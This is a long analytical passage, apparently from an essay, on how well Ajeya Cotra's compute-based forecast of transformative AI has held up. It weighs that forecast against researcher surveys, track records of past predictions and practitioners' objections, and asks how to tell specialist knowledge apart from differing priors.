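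So machine learning researchers as a group do object, at least to the claim that present methods will be enough. It doesn't follow that they expect advanced AI later than Cotra did. Grace's team also asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Cotra's model reached a 50% chance of transformative AI in about 2052, roughly eight years before the 2022 survey's date and five years after the 2023 survey's.

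These dates are hard to reconcile with the AAAI result unless many researchers expect someone to find a better method within twenty years or so. Suppose "unlikely" means a 25% chance that current approaches are enough. Replacing Cotra's 90% premise with 25% would lower her probability for 2050 from 47% to 13%, yet the researchers in Grace's survey gave roughly even odds by then. The two samples differ, but the expectation of a better method is the obvious explanation for the gap. The AAAI question had no date, so a person who expects such a method in 2028 and one who expects it in 2128 could both have answered "very unlikely".

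The survey dates depend heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 forecast was 2116 rather than 2047. People who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Few of the corrections to Cotra's inputs would move her date by as much as that change of wording. The dates also depend on the method of analysis. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and then a way to combine the curves.

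More recent surveys are less useful for this question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but people can favour this whatever they think about scaling.

### How the forecasts have done

Some of the dates in these surveys have passed, and AI has reached other milestones long before researchers expected. The forecast in the table is the year by which researchers gave a milestone even odds of being reached.

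| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | about 2022 | In 2023, researchers still expected it within ten years |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |
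| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, about the equations of fluid flow |

Researchers were too optimistic about laundry and far too pessimistic about mathematics, and their mathematics forecasts didn't improve as AI did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the newest wave of the AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. The median a year earlier was 2050, although the two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers. OpenAI published its solution less than two years after the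 December 2024 survey.

Mathematics may be an unusually bad case for forecasters, because a program can check the answers, which lets developers use reinforcement learning on an enormous number of problems. But forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other areas. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with the results. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most experts expected. AI reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the same date, also well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early.

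Todd finds that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But all three groups expected the 80% time horizon to be only three to three and a half hours at the end of 2026. By Todd's account, AI had already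 reached three hours in April, when the survey opened.

The same panel's organisers first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They later corrected this, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, because they had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert who was sure progress would be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

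Researchers were much too optimistic in at least one forecast, which was about computation itself. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* reported a combined forecast of a better than 75% chance that this would continue for ten years. Growth since 2020 has been about 3.6-fold a year. Over eight years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 10,000. Researchers therefore greatly overestimated how much computation developers would use, even though they greatly underestimated what developers would get out of AI.

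### What prominent practitioners have argued

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere and previously worked at Google DeepMind, has argued against relying on scale for several years. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between a model's training compute and its abilities is uncertain and changes quickly. Her later essay, "On the slow death of scaling", adds evidence that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* repeats two of her examples: Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

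These comparisons use model size, which is a poor guide to training compute. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama has 4% of Falcon's parameters but used about 19% of its compute. It also used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained on 366 billion tokens. Hooker is still right that a fivefold reduction in training compute within about seven months is large. In a compute-anchored forecast, though, it counts as algorithmic progress and makes the predicted date earlier.

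Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University, known for methods that let large models run on cheap hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that steady improvement in AI needs exponentially growing resources, which chips can't keep supplying for physical reasons. Arithmetic gets more efficient as transistors shrink, but moving data between memory and processor improves much more slowly. Recent gains came largely from features that chip designers can add only once, such as arithmetic with shorter numbers. He expected perhaps one or two more years of useful scaling. He also defines AGI to include physical work, for which data is expensive to collect, so part of his objection is about which event to forecast.

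Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, replied the same month in a post titled "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu argued that existing models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips and in smaller clusters, and left much of the chips' capacity idle. He thinks this leaves room for at least a tenfold increase in usable computation. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase would be used up in 1.8 years, which is within Dettmers's estimate. Fu and Dettmers may disagree less about chips than about how much AI can do with the computation chips will soon provide.

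If Dettmers is right and physical computation stops growing, but algorithms still improve threefold a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute would take 2.1 years instead of about one. Progress would continue, but the remaining wait would double. A year after his post, there is little sign of the limit. Todd finds that larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation at run time and better software for agents have all continued to produce gains.

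Ilya Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had been in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was now returning to an age of research. He didn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models still generalise much worse than people do. A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He nevertheless expected AI that learns as well as a person in five to 20 years. That range, 2030 to 2045, is entirely earlier than Cotra's median, so a practitioner can reject compute as the main driver of progress and still have shorter timelines than a compute-anchored model.

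Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, argued the other side in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (September 2025). He wrote that people see an AI make silly mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, although the measured trend has been steady for years. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At a 50% success rate, this came true early, with METR measuring a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. At an 80% success rate, the longest time horizon was only an hour and a half when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April.

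He also predicted that a model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals in 71% of comparisons in December 2025. By that test his prediction came true a year early, but the tasks, unlike most jobs, come with all the files and instructions needed.

Beren Millidge, who argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, takes a position between the two camps. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), Millidge accepts that bigger models trained with more compute get better, but thinks people now treat scaling as trivial when it takes much unwritten skill. On this view, the trend continues because many people keep fixing whatever breaks at each new model size.

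François Chollet, a well-known sceptic who created the widely used programming library Keras, designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC in 2019 to test whether AI can work out a new rule from a few examples. In June 2024 he said OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn effort away from other ideas. GPT-4o scored 5% on the puzzles that year. In December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation per puzzle. Chollet admitted he was surprised, called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

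He conceded more about the speed of progress than about its cause. He maintained that nobody could have got these results by putting more computation into GPT-4, and that o3 worked because it searched for solutions while answering. This was consistent with his earlier view, but anyone who had used that view to set a date would have been badly wrong.

### Choosing whom to believe

Experts disagree widely on some of these questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. All of them had relevant credentials, so a reader who deferred to a single expert could have adopted a forecast from either group.

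Averaging is safer than picking one. If one scores each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), then:

average error of the individuals = error of their average + variance among them

For one expert at 81% and another at 30%, the squared errors against OpenAI's computer-checked solution are 0.04 and 0.49, so a reader who picked one at random would expect an error of 0.26. The average of the two forecasts is about 56%, with an error of 0.20. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the forecasts. Variance can't be negative, so the average forecast's error is never larger than the expected error of a random pick. The more the experts disagree, the more averaging reduces the expected error compared with picking one expert at random.

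Averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. The 1,000 researchers who expected a famous mathematics problem to be solved in about 2054 were all looking at the same AI systems at the end of 2024, just before those systems improved sharply, so asking another thousand would probably have given the same date.

Choosing the most qualified individual wouldn't have worked either. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who does not train models, as one of the few people who predicted the mathematics breakthrough, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, called that prediction "pure fantasy". Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

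Track records are a better guide than credentials, but there isn't much of a record yet. Todd's scores cover a single 18-month period in which progress sped up. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress would have done well on nearly every question, so twenty correct answers might reflect one good guess. The company leaders who scored best also knew about unreleased models, which would make them better forecasters, and were raising money on the promise of rapid progress, which would make them sound optimistic even if progress were slowing down.

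## Telling specialist knowledge from a difference in priors

Company leaders who know about unreleased models have an advantage over outside forecasters. If a practitioner's objection to Cotra's model relies on such knowledge, readers should give it weight even if they can't check it. But people who know the same facts can also predict different dates because their priors differ. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the evidence at hand, and years of training models don't necessarily improve a person's priors.

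Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Specialist knowledge adds evidence, so it changes the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A difference in priors changes the odds a person starts from. For example, Jennifer Lin reportedly gave a 50% chance that even evolution's computation would not be enough, and Cotra gave 10%. Those are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so Lin would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine to move Cotra to 50%. Her result about the simplest networks was weaker evidence than that, so most of the gap was a difference in priors.

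### Four questions to ask of an objection

Four questions help to sort a particular objection:

- Was the fact behind it public in 2020?
- Did Cotra's report already state it?
- Could one of her advisers have supplied it?
- Did practitioners who knew it agree on what followed for the date?

An objection most clearly reflects specialist knowledge when it rests on a fact that was not public, that Cotra and her advisers lacked, and whose meaning was agreed on by the people who knew it. If the fact was public and Cotra overlooked it, the correction is equally useful whoever makes it. If she stated the fact but the critic weighs it differently, the critic's experience matters only if it is relevant to how much weight the fact deserves.

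Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020, according to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. GPT-3 came out about a month before she finished. Critics writing in 2022 or later could use two more years of results, an advantage that came from timing, not specialist training.

Some critics raised points that Cotra had already made. Karnofsky thought she mostly agreed with him about the report's weaknesses. For example, Alexander repeated in 2026 the complaint that her comparisons with nature aren't specific to 2020, but Cotra had told Filan five years earlier that her report had a section on it. She called the method "kind of timeless", because someone could have made much the same argument in 1960. To allow for this, she had made her estimate of the model's size so wide that moving it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress changed little. A critic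 can reasonably think ten years was too little, but that is a disagreement about how wide the estimate should be.

When Hoffmann's team showed that models need more data, Cotra moved her forecast date later, but a reader of her 2022 post thought a better training method could only make it earlier. Both accepted the measurement. They disagreed about its effect on the date because Cotra held model size fixed and the reader didn't.

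Here are the answers for five of the facts that critics relied on or that later turned out to matter:

| Fact | Public by mid-2020? | In Cotra's report? | Could an adviser have supplied it? | Agreement on the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data should grow in proportion to model size | No | As one possibility | No, specialists had measured it wrongly | No |
| Algorithms can improve much faster than they did on ImageNet | Partly | No | Probably | Yes, earlier |
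| Automated search works best where people have narrowed the options | Yes | Applied to one anchor only | Yes | No |
| Imitating people first makes long tasks cheaper to learn | Yes, from AlphaStar | Partly | Yes | No |
| Large companies pay less for computing than the advertised price | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, earlier |

The discount on computing is the nearest thing here to insider knowledge, and Cotra corrected it herself in 2022.

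### Who knew what

Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where she founded a student group for effective altruism and taught a course on the subject. In early 2021, she described her job as research on AI and cause prioritisation, which means comparing the problems a foundation might spend money on. She could follow a machine learning paper but had not trained models for a living.

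Her main technical help came from Paul Christiano, who had a doctorate in computer science and worked at OpenAI while she was writing. He had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. OpenAI researchers had also written her two most important technical sources, Kaplan's scaling law and Hernandez and Brown's study of algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten credits Christiano with the table comparing human designs with nature's, whose estimates span five orders of magnitude. He also supplied the summary of Katja Grace's survey that she relied on. He was her fiancé at the time, which gave her unusually good access to a practitioner but made him less independent than an outside reviewer.

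Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the companion report on the brain's computing power, is a philosopher by training and consulted experts on the technical questions. David Roodman, who reviewed Cotra's draft, is an economist. According to a former grantee replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the foundation's major reports usually went through a long expert review before publication. Cotra posted hers as a draft after an internal review. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that she had focused on the framework's structure, that many inputs weren't "pinned down well", and that she had not yet incorporated feedback from the previous few months.

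Christiano was well placed to spot the problem with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. In December 2021 he described a comparison between the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship and a modern one. With modern algorithms, someone could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, an improvement of only about 1.2 times a year over twenty years. But old algorithms could hardly reach the 2015 level with any amount of computation, so by that standard software had improved enormously. He concluded that the right measure depends on the question. Cotra's ImageNet rate, like the 1.2 figure, measured progress towards an old target. Christiano made this comparison more than a year after her report, so he may not have seen the problem in 2020, but seeing it required no secret information.

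The critics had very different backgrounds:

| Critic | Background at the time | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught AI safety theorist | Machines will use computation differently from brains |
| nostalgebraist | Pseudonymous blogger who fine-tuned and studied language models | The result depends on hardware prices continuing to fall |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Forecaster with graduate training in philosophy | The model dates the wrong event |
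| Jennifer Lin | Theoretical physicist turned AI safety researcher | A necessary architecture may be missing |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral student in machine learning | Algorithms improve faster, and the model is overconfident |
| Jacob Hilton | Researcher at OpenAI | The training requirement is about ten times too low |

Hilton, the only critic in the table who worked at a leading AI company when he objected, made the narrowest objection. It would move the forecast date by a few years, and Cotra accepted the result behind it. The broad objections, which could move the date by decades or remove it, came mostly from people who were no closer to large training runs than Cotra was. The group is small and leaves out practitioners who objected only in conversation, but it suggests that readers should be suspicious when someone cites hands-on experience to support a very large change in the date.

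### Doing a science and being able to discuss it

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, offer a useful way to describe Cotra's position. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a science, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists but had done none of their physics. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist from the field wrote answers to the same questions about it. Of nine specialists who read the answers, seven couldn't tell who was the physicist and two picked Collins.

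Collins and Evans think people acquire this ability by talking with practitioners for a long time. Someone who only reads the papers may not know which ones the field ignores, or which ideas have been widely tried but never written up.

Cotra seems to have had interactional expertise in at least part of the subject. When she explained the effective horizon length to Filan, who was doing a doctorate in AI, he asked whether it was just another name for noise in the adjustments that training makes to a network. She answered by comparing two cases. An image classifier that is told only half the time whether its answer was right needs more images, but it can process them in parallel. A robot making coffee has to complete several steps in order before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, even if that feedback has no noise.

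Cotra treated noise and horizon length separately because she expected noise in future tasks to resemble noise in existing ones, while horizons were growing. Game-playing programs had gone from optimizing for outcomes over the next seven seconds in 2015 to the next five or ten minutes in 2020. Hilton's team later analysed the effect of a longer horizon as extra noise, which is closer to Filan's suggestion. But Cotra's distinction was clear enough for practitioners to test, and drawing it requires more than reading the abstracts.

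Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper, which is much less support than she had on horizons or scaling laws. In Collins and Evans's terms, this is closer to knowing a field from reading its literature than from talking with the people who work in it. A critic with practical experience therefore had more of an advantage over her on this question than on the other two.

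A person can also have contributory expertise in machine learning without any in forecasting. Engineers get quick feedback on the models they train, but no one has had repeated practice at predicting when AI will transform the economy. Cotra had heard practitioners and others use AI's record to argue for very different dates. One reasoned that because AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, transformative AI was a thousand years away. Another thought that researchers had solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and needed only a couple of years to put them together.

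### Judging the anchors

Most of the criticism Cotra had received by 2021 concerned the weights on the anchors. Some people told her that the lifetime anchor would work, which would make transformative AI nearly affordable already. Others said that anything using less compute than repeating evolution would probably fail. These critics disagreed with one another more than with her, and they could not settle the disagreement using the facts they shared.

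Filan asked whether psychology could help. Some psychologists think that infants are born with a lot of built-in knowledge, and others that they learn nearly everything. The first view seems to favour the evolution anchor and the second the lifetime anchor. Cotra had stayed out of that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She also doubted that it would settle the weights, since a child might learn nearly everything using a learning method that took a billion years to evolve. If specialist knowledge would have helped here, it was knowledge of child development, in which machine learning researchers had no special expertise.

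She said she would put more weight on the short-horizon anchor if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies. Each level of such a game takes a good player an hour and gives no feedback until it is solved. A prediction like this is useful in a dispute over priors because both sides can say in advance what they expect.

Cotra gave less weight to the cheapest possibilities partly because she thought that if a million dollars could have bought transformative AI in 2020, someone would almost certainly have bought it already. She would still have expected this at a billion dollars, which many companies and individuals have, but was indifferent at $30 billion. Between a million and 30 billion, she reduced the probability linearly on a logarithmic scale of cost. If the line starts at zero at a million dollars, a billion-dollar route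 keeps about two-thirds of its original probability, so this discount was fairly mild.

The reasoning follows this formula:

P(a cheap route exists, given that nobody has taken it) = p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability one would otherwise give to a cheap route, and t is the chance that someone would have taken it by 2020 if it existed. Starting from p = 20%:

| Chance that someone would already have taken it | Probability that it exists |
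|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

People with short timelines told Cotra that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She conceded that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely.

Experience with machine learning helps in estimating p, because a practitioner may know that a method is promising or that several teams have quietly failed with it. But t depends on whether managers and investors would have recognised the opportunity and paid for it, which an economist or a venture capitalist might judge better. In 2020, practitioners at OpenAI could see that their company was betting on scale and most others weren't, but they could have read this either as a sign that the others were missing an opportunity or as a sign that the bet was poor.

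Later events suggest that Cotra's critics had a point about markets. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would have cost $200 million at the price she assumed for 2020. Many companies could have paid that, but OpenAI didn't finish training GPT-4 until 2022. Language models turned out to be worth many billions of dollars, so for at least two years companies had not built a very profitable technology that they could afford. This is an imperfect test, because GPT-4 used algorithms that researchers had improved since 2020 and was not transformative in Cotra's sense. The prospect of transformative AI might have attracted more money, but only if investors could have recognised it beforehand. In 2022 Cotra gave roughly a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion.

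### Why Cotra moved her date to 2040

Cotra published new estimates in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. (The model's spreadsheet gave 20% for 2036 when she used it in the interview with Filan.) In odds, the change for 2036 is

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

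so everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 counted as evidence about three times likelier if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. For 2050, where she went from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5.

These are the main reasons she gave in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, with those for an earlier date roughly in her order of importance:

| Reason | Effect on the date | Kind of reason |
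|---|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform the world | Earlier | Further thought |
| Such AI may not need to learn new skills quickly, so short tasks may be enough to train it | Earlier | Further thought |
| A scaled-up language model deserves explicit weight of its own | Earlier | Modelling choice |
| Successful AI attracts more research money and does some of the research | Earlier | Modelling choice |
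| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | Events |
| AI beat forecasts on some benchmarks | Earlier, by an unclear amount | Events |
| Computing in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Earlier | Technical correction |
| Models need more data than Kaplan's results suggested | Later | Technical correction |
| Language models had found few commercial uses | Later | Events |

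The correction to the price of computing has three parts. Cotra had based her price on a chip that was already being replaced by one that gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. Large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had used. Engineers had also learned to keep chips about 1.5 times busier. Together these come to a factor of 9.4, equivalent to about 1.8 years at growth of 3.6 times a year. Anyone who bought computing for a large laboratory would have known about the discounts, so on this point practitioners did know something that her report lacked.

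The data correction is a factor of about nine in the opposite direction. It almost exactly cancels the other correction, so together they explain almost none of the ten-year move. Cotra attributed her changes largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events.

The change she listed first relied on no measurement that was unavailable in 2020, which shows how much difference thinking could make. In 2020 she had pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. If people would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, automated AI researchers that made the work ten times faster would cut that to one year. She thanked Christiano and Carl Shulman,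 an independent researcher, for discussions of this idea.

Giving explicit weight to a scaled-up language model was also a modelling choice. The short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, but a language model gets feedback about once a second. Using one second instead lowers the compute requirement by a factor of 32, which shortens the timeline by 2.7 years at growth of 3.6 times a year.

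One reply to Cotra's post did draw on knowledge of how research works. It argued that AI research is often short of computation rather than people, even for small experiments, so automating the researchers might not speed it up many times over. The recent benchmark results that had impressed Cotra came mostly from fairly simple techniques and a great deal of computation. People who run experiments know better than a foundation analyst how long they wait for chips, but they would have to guess how thousands of automated researchers would use the same chips. The 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues later inferred at Anthropic is substantial but far short of tenfold.

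### Whether institutional pressure chose the date

Alexander attributes the late date to one input that Cotra got badly wrong. A commenter on his February 2026 essay suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer beforehand. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter accused her of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of deception. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra later revised her timelines in the same direction as opinion around her, although she said that events were not the main cause. Carlsmith had done the same with his estimate of the risk from AI.

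Alexander answered that he had considered this explanation and now believed it less. He said Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress in machine learning, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate, and that her other inputs were more or less right. The reader pointed out that her 2022 post made several other changes that shortened the forecast, so she had more freedom than Alexander suggested.

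Alexander and Kokotajlo, neither of whom trained models for a living, got medians about 35 years apart by putting different inputs into the same spreadsheet. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten reported that Alexander's preferred inputs moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, assumed slower economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo recalled replacing each value with one he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030.

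But the freedom to adjust a date doesn't show that anyone adjusted it. Some of Cotra's judgement calls made the forecast later, such as assuming slower progress than the ImageNet rate and giving less weight to routes that need little compute. Others made it earlier. She assumed the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, though it had recently been taking three or four, because she had heard good things about upcoming chips. She also let spending rise to a level that some readers found absurd. Someone who wanted a safely distant date could easily have made it later.

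A milder effect is harder to rule out. Cotra told Filan that she would have been nervous if her final weights had produced a very different result from equal weights. This is a sensible check for mistakes, but it also gives a forecaster a reason to reconsider whichever weights lead to a surprising answer. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down their weights before calculating the date.

Yudkowsky's version does not depend on Cotra's motives. He argues that a bureaucracy that orders a long report will somehow assign it to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. Evidence of Cotra's honesty can't refute this, because the claim is about how the foundation chose her. Testing it would require looking at what else the foundation commissioned and funded.

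People who had worked with the foundation provided some of that evidence in their replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The former grantee agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarized the foundation's position in 2020. But its staff had once declined to tell his research group their views, because they didn't want grantees to adopt them. The foundation also published one report with considerably longer timelines and, in 2023, Davidson's report, which had shorter ones. An engineer on Davidson's project said that its basic model and argument existed by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT made short timelines respectable.

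Another reply supports the suspicion of pressure. Its author recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but keep this private, because they feared that others would see AI as important to get involved in but not as dangerous. That fear would be a reason to publish later dates than one believes, though nothing connects it to Cotra's calculation. The defence also doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who had asked whether people with shorter timelines ever controlled much of the money, because an unpublished spreadsheet doesn't show that they did.

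It is also unclear which date would have pleased people. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would find them too short. Social pressure from her own circle would have pushed her towards earlier dates. Correcting the growth rates already accounts for most of the error, so pressure would mainly help explain why nobody examined the rate of algorithmic progress more closely before she published.

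### Whether the necessary skill can be written down

In 2026 Yudkowsky argued that the report had failed because its format couldn't contain the knowledge that mattered. He retold a story about a retired engineer who is called back to fix a machine, marks the fault with chalk, and charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky compared the report's 169 pages of equations and graphs to the $5 part, which anyone can order. In his view, reaching the right conclusion takes informal knowledge that people mostly pass on through apprenticeship, and a dialogue like his own conveys it better than a report.

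Knowledge of this kind exists. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Training a large model seems to be similar, since AI laboratories compete to hire people who have done it before.

In both the story and Collins's study, though, outsiders could check whether the expert had the skill by seeing whether the machine started or the laser worked. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the expert's surroundings are regular enough to predict and the expert has had many chances to learn from the results. Engineers who train models meet both conditions when they predict whether a run will fail.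 But nobody has had such chances to learn when predicting the arrival of transformative AI, because it has never happened.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate but wrong about how progress would happen, since it has so far come mainly from extending the existing approach. Getting the direction right once is weak evidence of skill, since someone guessing between "earlier" and "later" would be right half the time. Because he didn't train models for a living either, his success isn't evidence that practitioners have tacit knowledge.

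A former market analyst in the same discussion made the more modest suggestion that Cotra could have described several possible developments, and how to respond to each, instead of publishing a figure. In 2015 he had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later, and reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He persuaded his employer to take this approach. Cotra's anchors were even further apart than his estimates.

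Without a published estimate, a foundation would still have had to decide how much to spend on AI and how soon, and its staff would have relied on private estimates. Cotra's spreadsheet let Hobbhahn identify, in 2022, that its rate of algorithmic progress was too slow, and let anyone else change the rate and see how the date moved. Yudkowsky declined to publish probabilities for particular years because he feared they would be worse than his intuitions, so nobody could find and correct an individual wrong input in his forecast.
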